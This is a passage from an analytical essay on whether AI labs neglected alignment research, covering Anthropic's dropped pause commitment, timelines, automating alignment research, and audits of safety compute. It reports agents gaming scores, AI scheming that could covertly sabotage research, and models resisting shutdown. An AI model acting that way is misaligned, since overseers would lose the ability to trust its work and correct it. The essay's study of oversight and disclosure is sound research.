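None of this shows how much Anthropic has committed to the bet, because even a lab that had almost lost interest in the subject could afford a project like the April experiment. It cost $18,000 plus salaries, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

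Both studies also involved the Anthropic Fellows Program, which hosted part of the April work and included Chen, the August study's lead author. Anthropic uses open models for all fellows' projects, so the small models aren't evidence that it refused the researchers better ones. But fellowship projects are weak evidence of what the permanent staff are doing. Anthropic's 2023 research portfolio included scalable oversight but promised it no budget, so these projects can't be compared with a promised figure, as Superalignment's compute could.

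### The promise to pause

Critics who accuse Anthropic of neglecting safety usually point to changes in its Responsible Scaling Policy rather than to its research. The policy, adopted in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. Anthropic committed to pausing a model's development and deployment if the model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy and dropped that commitment.

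The old promise had always had an exception. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in a later version let it do so if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

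Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The capability levels had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were out before the studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards Anthropic would eventually need were beyond any one company. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

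Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies mainly on an argument about competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

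Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had pushed for the change for about a year and thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. For example, security staff may have focused on preventing model theft at the expense of more ordinary protections. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to stop.

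Karnofsky also wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the required security standards by then without a pause, or restrictions that would amount to one. A critic can reply that Anthropic gave up the promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. Karnofsky thinks the pause would have been a mistake, so he sees the same facts as a reason to change the rule in time. Which view is right depends on whether a pause by one company would make the world safer, and Anthropic's research record can't show that.

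Anthropic doesn't deny that competition influenced the decision. The decision therefore meets part of the definition of neglect, because the company withdrew a safety measure it had promised, partly to avoid falling behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They thought it was better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep.

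The new policy contains a narrower promise. If Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it has not yet matched. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

A rule about stopping differs from a research bet. It requires little of the company until the threshold is reached, and then it may require an enormous sacrifice, while research uses people and chips all the time. The two can also change independently: a lab could keep a strict stopping rule while spending nothing on scalable oversight, or drop the rule and double its spending. Anthropic's decision is good evidence of how it expects to act when safety conflicts with its competitive position, but much weaker evidence that it has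 underfunded any particular line of alignment research.

The two are somewhat connected, because a rule that could stop a launch gives people inside the company a reason to work on whatever would satisfy it. Karnofsky credits the old policy with much of Anthropic's progress against jailbreaks. The policy led researchers to prioritize classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Those classifiers are a near-term safeguard, so losing this pressure wouldn't necessarily hurt weak-to-strong research.

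The old policy also included a requirement closer to alignment. Once a model could do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. This requirement would have been a strong reason to fund methods for checking whether a model is aligned. The new policy recommends that the whole industry provide such an explanation, at a higher capability threshold, but Anthropic no longer commits to providing one unilaterally.

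The criticism grew much louder when Anthropic went public. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the MisAnthropic Statement, which accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the organizers also cited the February decision. The signers included Nobel Prize and Turing Award winners, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and the accelerationist known as Beff Jezos. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) described a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that had helped create it.

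People who want AI to slow down and people who want it to speed up are unlikely to have signed for the same reasons, but they agreed that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its reputation. Their charge is more about the race to build self-improving AI than the choice between alignment methods. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the stock market launch that an obsession with safety had been in the company's "DNA from the start", but he would have had good reason to tell new investors this whether or not it was true.

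Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could have given a more useful assurance by promising a minimum level of staff or investment for the safety goals it now publishes. Unlike a promise to pause, this wouldn't have required the company to stop while its competitors carried on, and it would have given outsiders a number to hold it to.

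## Whether shorter timelines justify the changes

Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given short timelines as one reason for changing what they work on. If powerful AI may be only a few years away, a lab would be foolish to stick to a research plan it made when it expected more time. Spelled out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Powerful AI looks closer now than it did when the labs announced their plans.
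2. With less time left, quick projects are worth more compared with slow ones.
3. AI will soon be able to do the slow research itself.
4. A lab can therefore spend less on its old alignment programme without neglecting safety.

There is good evidence that AI progress has sped up, but most of that evidence is newer than the decisions it would have to justify. Even if a lab were right about everything else in the argument, it could still be wrong to spend less on alignment research.

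### How far timelines have moved

In autumn 2025, OpenAI gave its first official dates for automating its own research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the company was aiming for a system with the skills of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal on time. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI has kept the 2028 date, although it now describes a researcher that works under human supervision.

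Agents already do a lot of the research work at OpenAI. Until June 2026, their total running time was less than the time the company's researchers worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. But people still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

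The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. It adds that the speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other labs' models. Outsiders can't check the full case. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

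Some well-informed people did not expect this. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the evidence that Anthropic's Mythos model was speeding up AI research "extremely limited". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, was also surprised. In January 2026, the best model METR had tested succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert five hours. Cotra guessed that this figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March it was already about 12 hours, though with a huge margin of error (5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too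 conservative.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took METR's findings to show that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious, concluding that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration because of what it expected from future models.

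Lab leaders' forecasts have moved too, but by less than the headlines suggest. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in October 2026 Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. Part of that drop is the passing of time. In calendar dates, the window moved from roughly 2029–2031 to late 2028–late 2029. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to the news site Digg. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, presumably a higher standard than Legg's, so they may disagree less than their dates suggest.

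Some experts still doubt that automated research will bring a rapid acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, describes observers who see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing tools. METR's estimate makes that position harder to hold about Anthropic but doesn't refute it, because most of the evidence is about tasks with clear answers, and AI may help much less with other tasks.

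Timelines have probably shortened, but that explains very little of OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team. The 2023 announcement already allowed for superintelligence within the decade. The team's deadline was July 2027, eight months before OpenAI now hopes to have an automated researcher, so the team would still have finished in time if it had kept to its schedule.

The order of events also counts against this explanation. OpenAI refused the team's requests for computing power in 2023 and early 2024 and closed the team in May 2024. METR measures the recent acceleration against a slower period that ran from March 2024 to October 2025. OpenAI's executives may have known more than outsiders, since they had promising early results on reasoning models by mid-2023. But if those results convinced them that powerful AI was closer, they had more reason to provide the computing power they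 were promising at about the same time. When Altman and Brockman defended the company's approach in May 2024, they cited the value of testing and feedback, not a new forecast.

Short timelines explain later decisions better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cited them when it gave up full reverse-engineering in December 2025, and its colleagues cited them when they turned to Gemini. But even in these cases, the expected dates had moved only modestly. The company's April 2025 plan, which favoured debate, already treated powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, and Hassabis's new window ends only slightly earlier.

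### Why a nearer deadline favours quick work

Suppose a lab must choose between a four-year project and a one-year project that would be equally valuable once finished. Finishing counts only if it happens before some deadline, such as the day the lab builds a system too powerful for its existing methods. Nobody knows when that will be. The simplest assumption is that the deadline is equally likely to arrive in any month, provided it hasn't arrived already. This is called an *exponential distribution*, and it gives a simple formula for the chance of finishing in time:

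chance of finishing = e^(−length of project ÷ average time to deadline)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. To get the slow project's relative value, divide its chance of finishing by the quick project's.

| Average time to deadline | Four-year project finishes | One-year project finishes | Relative value of the slow project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 67% | 90% | 0.74 |
| 7 years | 56% | 87% | 0.65 |
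| 3 years | 26% | 72% | 0.37 |
| 1 year | 2% | 37% | 0.05 |

If the average time to the deadline falls from ten years to three, the slow project loses half its relative value. The lab should now prefer it only if it is worth at least 2.7 times as much as the quick one, up from 1.35 times. That is a good reason to change the mix of research, but not to stop all slow work, because a method that might solve most of the problem could easily be worth three times as much as a better misuse filter.

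The seven-year row is probably a fairer starting point for OpenAI, which in 2023 thought superintelligence might arrive by 2030. From there, the drop to three years reduces the slow project's relative value by a bit over 40% instead of half. The last row covers Cotra's most dramatic scenario, in which the acceleration compounds and, she calculated, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In that case hardly any four-year project would be worth starting. But this extrapolation dates from November 2026, so labs can use it to decide what to do next but not to justify what they did before.

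The model omits several factors, most of which would favor the slow project. One is the value of partial results. If the four-year project yielded half its value after two years, its relative value would fall from 0.82 to 0.54 as the average deadline moved from ten years to three, instead of from 0.74 to 0.37. Alignment research often produces partial results, such as OpenAI's early weak-to-strong paper.

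The comparison also leaves out what the quick team does after its first year. If it starts another one-year project each year, it would finish an average of 3.1 of the four with a ten-year deadline and 1.9 with a three-year one. To match the whole series, the slow project must be worth 4.7 quick ones with the ten-year deadline and 7.1 with the three-year one. Counting the later projects makes quick work look better under both deadlines, so shorter timelines make less difference. They raise the value the slow project needs by about half, whereas they doubled it in the simple model.

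A lab partway through a slow project should count only the time remaining when deciding whether to continue. A four-year project with a year to go has the same chance of finishing as a new one-year project, so short timelines are a poor reason to drop it. This argument gives little support for keeping Superalignment, because the team still had more than three years to go when OpenAI closed it.

Unfinished work may keep its value if AI can complete it. A lab that spends two years defining a problem, collecting data and working out which approaches fail could hand this work to an automated researcher. The results of quick projects can soon go out of date. Engineers may have to rebuild a probe for one Gemini model when the next arrives, but the timelines model is based on the assumption that anything the lab finishes stays useful.

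The labs partly control the deadline, and this is the biggest omission from the argument that shorter timelines justify the changes. OpenAI slowed its own training after the Hugging Face attack. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic doubled its pace while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. One company can't set the deadline for the whole industry, and Anthropic argues that stopping alone would do little good. But a leading lab can't treat the shortage of time entirely as bad luck, because its own work contributes to the shortage.

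Quick projects can include research on scalable oversight as well as safeguards for current models. A debate experiment may take a few months, and Claude agents spent five days on their first weak-to-strong study. A nearer deadline is a good reason to divide oversight research into shorter projects, as OpenAI's Alignment Oversight team does, and to be wary of trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, which nobody expected to finish soon. But it gives little reason to choose between a three-month project on debate and one on misuse filters.

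### Leaving the slow research to AI

A lab with three years left might reasonably spend them building an AI that can do alignment research, then have it do the work that would have taken people ten years. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes the most careful case for this. He uses Leike's term *alignment MVP* ("minimum viable product") for an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts.

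Carlsmith argues that building such a system can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, and is probably much easier. People who could align a superintelligence could also build this system, and would then have much faster help with the remaining work. He also thinks it might work even if people could never align a superintelligence by themselves. Companies already assume something similar about AI's abilities. They expect to automate AI research step by step and let the improved systems continue, rather than have people design superintelligence by hand.

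The difficulty is checking the work. An AI may tell reviewers what they want to hear, or find a way to score well without solving the problem, as Anthropic's agents repeatedly did in April 2026. It may also produce work that reviewers don't know how to judge. OpenAI's 2022 plan assumed that checking research is much easier than doing it. Carlsmith sees reason to doubt this, because human experts still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. Reviewers also usually have grounds to believe that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but they may not have grounds to believe this of an AI.

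The two ways to check a piece of research are to examine the work itself and to examine the process that produced it. For example, a reader who doubts a physics textbook can work through its claims or find out who wrote and reviewed it. Scalable oversight methods such as debate help with examining the work itself.

Weak-to-strong research helps people judge the process because it studies how a model behaves on tasks that its supervisor can't grade. Suppose people can check easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones. They can train a model on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on the hard ones.

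Both of OpenAI's main research bets from 2023 are therefore part of what a lab would need before it could trust an automated researcher. Automated research and oversight are what economists call *complements*, because having more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose agents produce 100 research results a week and people can reliably check only ten. Ten times as many agents would still leave the lab with ten results it can trust, while an oversight method that let the same people check 50 would give it five times as many. Faster automation is thus a reason to spend more on oversight.

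Carlsmith has a good reply to this objection, which is to start with the research that is easiest to check. Some of it aims to improve a single score, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where reviewers can repeat an experiment or test a prediction. People have a good record of judging that kind of work, but a much weaker one with what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as safety strategy or theories of agency, where they can only think about and discuss arguments.

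An automated researcher that could do only experimental work could still run thousands of tests of oversight methods. Carlsmith suggests, for example, keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Researchers would then ask physicists who don't know string theory to reproduce those results with the model's help, using various oversight methods. Or they could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see which kind of AI assistance helps those people notice the errors. The best methods could then help people check conceptual research they can't judge well now.

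This reply makes the automation plan much more plausible. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experimental work like today's would be enough to build an alignment MVP, without major untestable advances in theory. Anthropic's two studies fit the early part of the plan, since the agents worked on problems with clear scores. Nobody has tested the later part, in which the results help people judge research that has no such score. The one weak-to-strong method that Anthropic tried on a production model made no clear difference.

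But the reply can't justify a lab that stops working on oversight and waits for AI to take over that work. On that argument, oversight is one of the first things to automate, and people at the lab must still choose which tests resemble the real problem, set them up and decide whether the results mean anything. A lab that had kept its oversight researchers would be much better placed to do this than one that had let them go.

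Companies have commercial reasons to work on oversight, but a solution might arrive only after AI research has already accelerated dangerously. Customers want reliable answers to questions they can't check themselves, and a lab that wants AI to improve its own models has to know whether the improvements are real. Carlsmith accepts that these incentives are reassuring up to a point. However, a lab can usually try again when a mistake in ordinary AI research ruins a training run, but it may not get another chance if a mistake in the safety case for a very powerful system goes unnoticed.

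Checking becomes harder still if an AI is *scheming*, or secretly working towards goals of its own. It could covertly sabotage research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks that the first systems able to do top-level alignment research may well not be schemers, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble current models. OpenAI would have to make sure they aren't scheming while its models' written reasoning becomes less informative. The company wrote that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, or AI that keeps building better AI). It also said it couldn't assume that alignment would keep pace with its systems' other abilities.

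### Why a new mix doesn't explain a smaller total

Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, 60 on slow projects and 40 on quick ones. Shorter timelines can justify moving 30 people from the slow projects to the quick ones. But if the slow projects lose 30 people and the quick ones gain none, then 30 people have left safety research, and a preference for quick work can't explain why.

An executive could try to explain the changes with the deadline model. As the average deadline falls from ten years to three, even a one-year project's chance of finishing in time falls from 90% to 72%, so each researcher achieves less on average. But a nearer deadline also leaves less time for universities and governments to solve the problem instead, and it doesn't reduce the amount of work. If a safety programme needs 40 researcher-years, four people can finish it in ten years, but the lab needs 13 or 14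 to finish it in three.

Automation might eventually reduce the number of people a lab needs, since agents could do some of those 40 years of work, but the lab would still need chips to run them. Carlsmith lists a shortage of resources among the main ways the plan could fail, along with bad checking and scheming. Even a lab with an excellent automated researcher could fail to give it enough compute, staff time or attention from management. A company that says AI will do its alignment research should therefore be able to say how much compute it has reserved for it.

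OpenAI's data suggest that other projects soon take up chips that nobody has reserved. On 7 August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra models because of early signs of their hacking ability. Over the next week, the compute it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and a larger share for other models offset about 85% of that decline. OpenAI concluded that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise". These were training workloads, not a safety budget, but the same would presumably happen to chips an alignment team gave up.

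Safety researchers who expect AI to take over much of their work also disagree about which kind of safety work most needs more effort. Some think the field now puts too much effort into scheming compared with scalable oversight. One researcher thinks it has put too little into getting good work from AI on questions that are extremely hard to check, into AI control (limiting the harm that a scheming AI could do), and into building misaligned models on purpose to study them. This researcher has no strong view on whether scheming as a whole gets too much effort. They attribute only about a third of the risk to schemers that appear before AI makes human researchers obsolete, but would still put about one and a half times as much effort into those schemers as into the later risks, because the early schemers are easier to work on. People in this debate have updated towards shorter timelines and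 still don't conclude that oversight needs less money.

One critic of OpenAI's early plan to automate alignment research suggested, without fully believing it, that the plan made sense for a safety team with very little influence. Such a team can't slow the company down, but it can prepare the tools for automation in case a frightening accident makes the company's leaders care more. On this view, automation is a fallback for a weak team, even if every technical argument for it is sound.

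Leike argued for automation partly on the grounds that once AI did much of the research, a company could easily move GPUs from improving its models to aligning them. He also argued that an alignment team would find it easier to ask for more resources than to ask colleagues to stop something they were excited about. But OpenAI refused requests from his own team, which suggests otherwise. Automated researchers would run on the same chips, so a team that can't get them for its own experiments will probably struggle to get them for its agents.

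## What figures on staff, computing power and publications can show

Most of what outsiders know about how labs treat their safety teams comes from current and former employees. Figures could settle some of the disputes, because three of the six tests depend on quantities: whether the lab funded its old plan at the promised scale, whether the freed resources stayed within safety, and whether the work meant to replace the old plan grew. To answer these questions, an outsider would need to know how much compute and how many staff each research area had before and after the change.

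Such figures would be useful for detecting neglect, because a lab that neglects safety moves resources out of it or never supplies them. They would be much less useful for telling justified reallocation from motivated updating, because both leave most of the resources in safety and differ in how good the lab's reasons were.

### Anthropic's 6%

One of the few direct figures comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that labs measure three things, including how they divide their compute. The company chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted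 in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

This 6% isn't directly comparable to the 1–2% that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received, because the two percentages have different bases. Anthropic's is a share of research compute, which presumably excludes most of the chips that serve customers. If research took half of the company's compute, 6% of it would be 3% of the total, and that would cover all of Anthropic's safety work, not one team's. A single week's figure may also be unrepresentative, since a large training run would lower the safety share even if no one did less safety research.

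According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure the company's total safety effort. Safety's share of compute could be much smaller than its share of researchers. Suppose 24 of a lab's 100 researchers work on safety, and each uses a fifth as much compute as each of the others. They would account for about 6% of the compute (24 ÷ (24 + 76 × 5) ≈ 0.06).

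A safety team may use little compute because its work needs little, but a lab that denied its safety researchers chips could give the same explanation. The Superalignment team used little compute, by most accounts because OpenAI refused its requests. A better measure would be the share of compute requests that a lab grants to its safety teams, compared with the share it grants to everyone else. A team that uses 2% of the compute and gets nearly everything it asks for probably doesn't need much more. Neglect is much more likely if the team gets a quarter of what it asks for while product teams get most of theirs.

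Because there is no promised share to compare it with, the 6% is mainly useful as a baseline, provided the company repeats the measurement with the same definitions. Anthropic says it will let independent evaluators from several organizations monitor figures like these.

### Securities filings, tax returns and disclosure laws

Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so a figure in a securities filing deserves more trust than one in a blog post. Citing Anthropic's filings before its stock market launch, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. None of these totals separates safety research from the company's other work.

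Dollars would be a poor measure of support for safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Yet in the third quarter it spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. A company that has so much cash and still pays a premium for chips is short of chips, not money. It could pay its safety researchers extremely well and still leave them waiting for chips to run their experiments.

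Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Investors may worry about those costs, while recruits and regulators want to hear that safety gets plenty of resources. A lab therefore has reason to describe the same budget differently to each audience, which is another reason to give them all the same audited number.

Farrow and Marantz reported in the New Yorker that OpenAI's tax filings no longer listed safety among its most significant activities. Because OpenAI was founded to make AGI safe, the omission is slight evidence of neglect. But the wording of the filings could have changed independently of the number of researchers or the amount of money OpenAI assigned to safety.

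Disclosure laws have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent state laws require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices. A lab can describe its practices accurately without revealing that only two people carry them out. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) recommends that companies add compute figures to the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, which suggests that the law doesn't already require those figures.

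### Who left OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, made the best-known estimate of safety staff. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that he said in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on issues related to AGI safety and only about 16 were left. By then he had no access to company records, though he still had friends there.

The known departures make Kokotajlo's estimate plausible. Goldman names Sutskever, Leike and eight others who left. Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and Kokotajlo himself had left earlier that year, which brings the total to the 14 that his estimate implies. Kokotajlo may have counted different people, and some departures may never have become public. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record, but Goldman reports no competing count.

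However, the estimate counts only departures from the original staff, so it doesn't show how many people were doing the work afterwards. If OpenAI had hired ten new safety researchers in the meantime, it would have had 26, a fall of 13% instead of 47%. Ten newcomers might not replace people who had helped invent the research programme, but an outsider also needs the number of hires to judge whether OpenAI was shrinking its safety work.

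Kokotajlo thought people were "sort of individually giving up" as the company became more commercial, though he said he couldn't speak for all of them.

Figures for each research area are harder to find. *Google Deepmind*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists seven safety teams or groups at the company, including amplified oversight, interpretability and loss of control, but gives no headcount for any of them. Google DeepMind's own growth figures don't break down its AGI safety team by topic either.

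### Growing totals, flexible labels and missing papers

Leading labs' compute is growing so fast that a safety team can get more compute even as its share falls. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. A lab might, for instance, give safety 2% of 100 units in one year and 1% of 1,000 units a few years later. The share would halve but the amount would rise from 2 units to 10, so a critic will probably quote the share and the lab will quote the amount.

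Even the amount of computing power a team receives can give too favourable an impression, because experiments on larger models need more of it. For example, if a team's share grew from 2 units in the first year to 10 now, but testing an oversight method on the lab's newest model went from needing 0.5 units to 5, the team could run only two such tests now, compared with four then. This matters less for research on small models, such as Anthropic's first automated weak-to-strong study.

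A lab's reported safety total depends on what it counts as safety. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a lab's compute report, in which 64% goes to research that improves capabilities, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse. If all the other research is about safety, the lab could truthfully say that safety research takes 4% of its compute, or 5.9% of its research compute (4 ÷ 68). If it also counts the classifiers, the safety share of its total compute rises to 8% with no new research. The classifiers also have more requests to check as the lab gains customers, so a safety total that includes them will tend to rise with sales.

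Fixed definitions would prevent some of this. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes definitions that a company couldn't easily escape by redescribing its work. Westover and Sheffield want to limit the compute that labs spend on making AI more capable, so they would rather classify safety work as capabilities work by mistake than the reverse. Dean and Larsen similarly count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety.

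These definitions are sensible for a cap on capabilities research, but they would hide much of the research at issue here. A better weak-to-strong method, for example, might also make a chatbot more useful. A lab could double its work on such methods, and a report using these definitions might show only an increase in capabilities research. To judge whether a lab kept to its alignment plans, outsiders would need a separate category for research that serves both purposes.

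Counts of published papers also miss work that researchers don't publish. The review's *Google Deepmind* entry lists 14 publications, none with "debate" in the title. The lab still had not published its debate experiments in July 2026, but the entry also omits the lab's published theoretical work on debate, which may appear elsewhere in the review.

Classifying the 14 publications is difficult too. Three are clearly about interpretability. Another three, on steering Gemini, detecting deception and explaining why models resist being shut down, could count as interpretability or something else, so the topic's share is between 21% and 43%. The count also gives equal weight to a long paper and a short article about the same plan. Counting authors instead of papers doesn't help much, because Rohin Shah, one of the lab's senior safety researchers, is an author of eight of the 14 and can't have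 given each the same amount of time.

A lab can also influence what its researchers publish. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish, and that this had a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI. If he was right, a fall in OpenAI's safety papers could reflect tighter control over publication, less research or both. Publication counts are therefore poor evidence that work has stopped, and are most useful for showing that it exists.

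### A disclosure that would help

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that companies should regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors verify the reports. His example divides compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers. Reports with these categories would show whether safety's overall share was falling, but not whether a lab had moved from scalable oversight to misuse filters, because both could count as safety.

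The most useful report for judging a change of research plan would be a yearly table of compute and staff by research area. It would put any promised figure beside the actual one and state what the promise was a share of. The numbers here are invented:

| Research area | Compute promised | Compute used | Staff last year | Staff this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 20 units | 8 units | 25 | 14 |
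| Interpretability | None | 3 units | 12 | 12 |
| Evaluations | None | 9 units | 15 | 24 |
| Near-term safeguards | None | 30 units | 40 | 41 |
| All other work | None | 950 units | 1,400 | 2,100 |

This lab lost 11 people from scalable oversight while its other safety teams grew by ten, which is consistent with reallocation within safety. The compute figures are much worse for the lab, because oversight received only 8 of the 20 units it was promised. Safety as a whole received 50 of the lab's 1,000 units, or 5%, but 30 of those 50 ran safeguards for its current products.

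The lab should keep its definitions fixed from year to year. If it must change one, it should recalculate the previous year's figures so that readers can distinguish reclassified staff from new hires. The report should include the share of each area's compute requests that the lab granted. Auditors should also have quarterly figures, since a yearly total could hide a sudden cut, like the one OpenAI's Superalignment team may have faced after the 2023 board crisis.

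According to Lifland, an auditor would have to check that the compute it can see is used as the company claims, and that the company isn't hiding any more. Hiding compute can make the share used for safety look larger than it is. If a lab uses 10 units for safety and reports a total of 500 when it has 1,000, it can claim 2% instead of 1%.

Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than all the compute a lab uses for safety research. Auditors could reduce the error by examining the safety projects directly. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute labelled as safety went to something else, a sample of 30 would include at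 least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30), though the auditor would still have to recognize it. If only 2% was mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%.

A lab could reasonably withhold its exact supply of chips, the design of its next model and the details of unpublished methods, because competitors could learn from them. It could report compute relative to a base year, with its 2023 supply set at 100, and show the real totals only to the auditor. It could also withhold the names of staff and any evaluation results that would help someone build a weapon. But it would be hard to justify hiding the number of people who work on scalable oversight, because a competitor would learn very little from it.

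Labs have already let outsiders examine material they wouldn't publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that included five passages missing from the public one. METR also saw a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to indicate where nonpublic evidence affected its conclusions. An auditor of safety budgets could work the same way, provided the lab couldn't stop it from publishing whether the actual figure matched the promised one.
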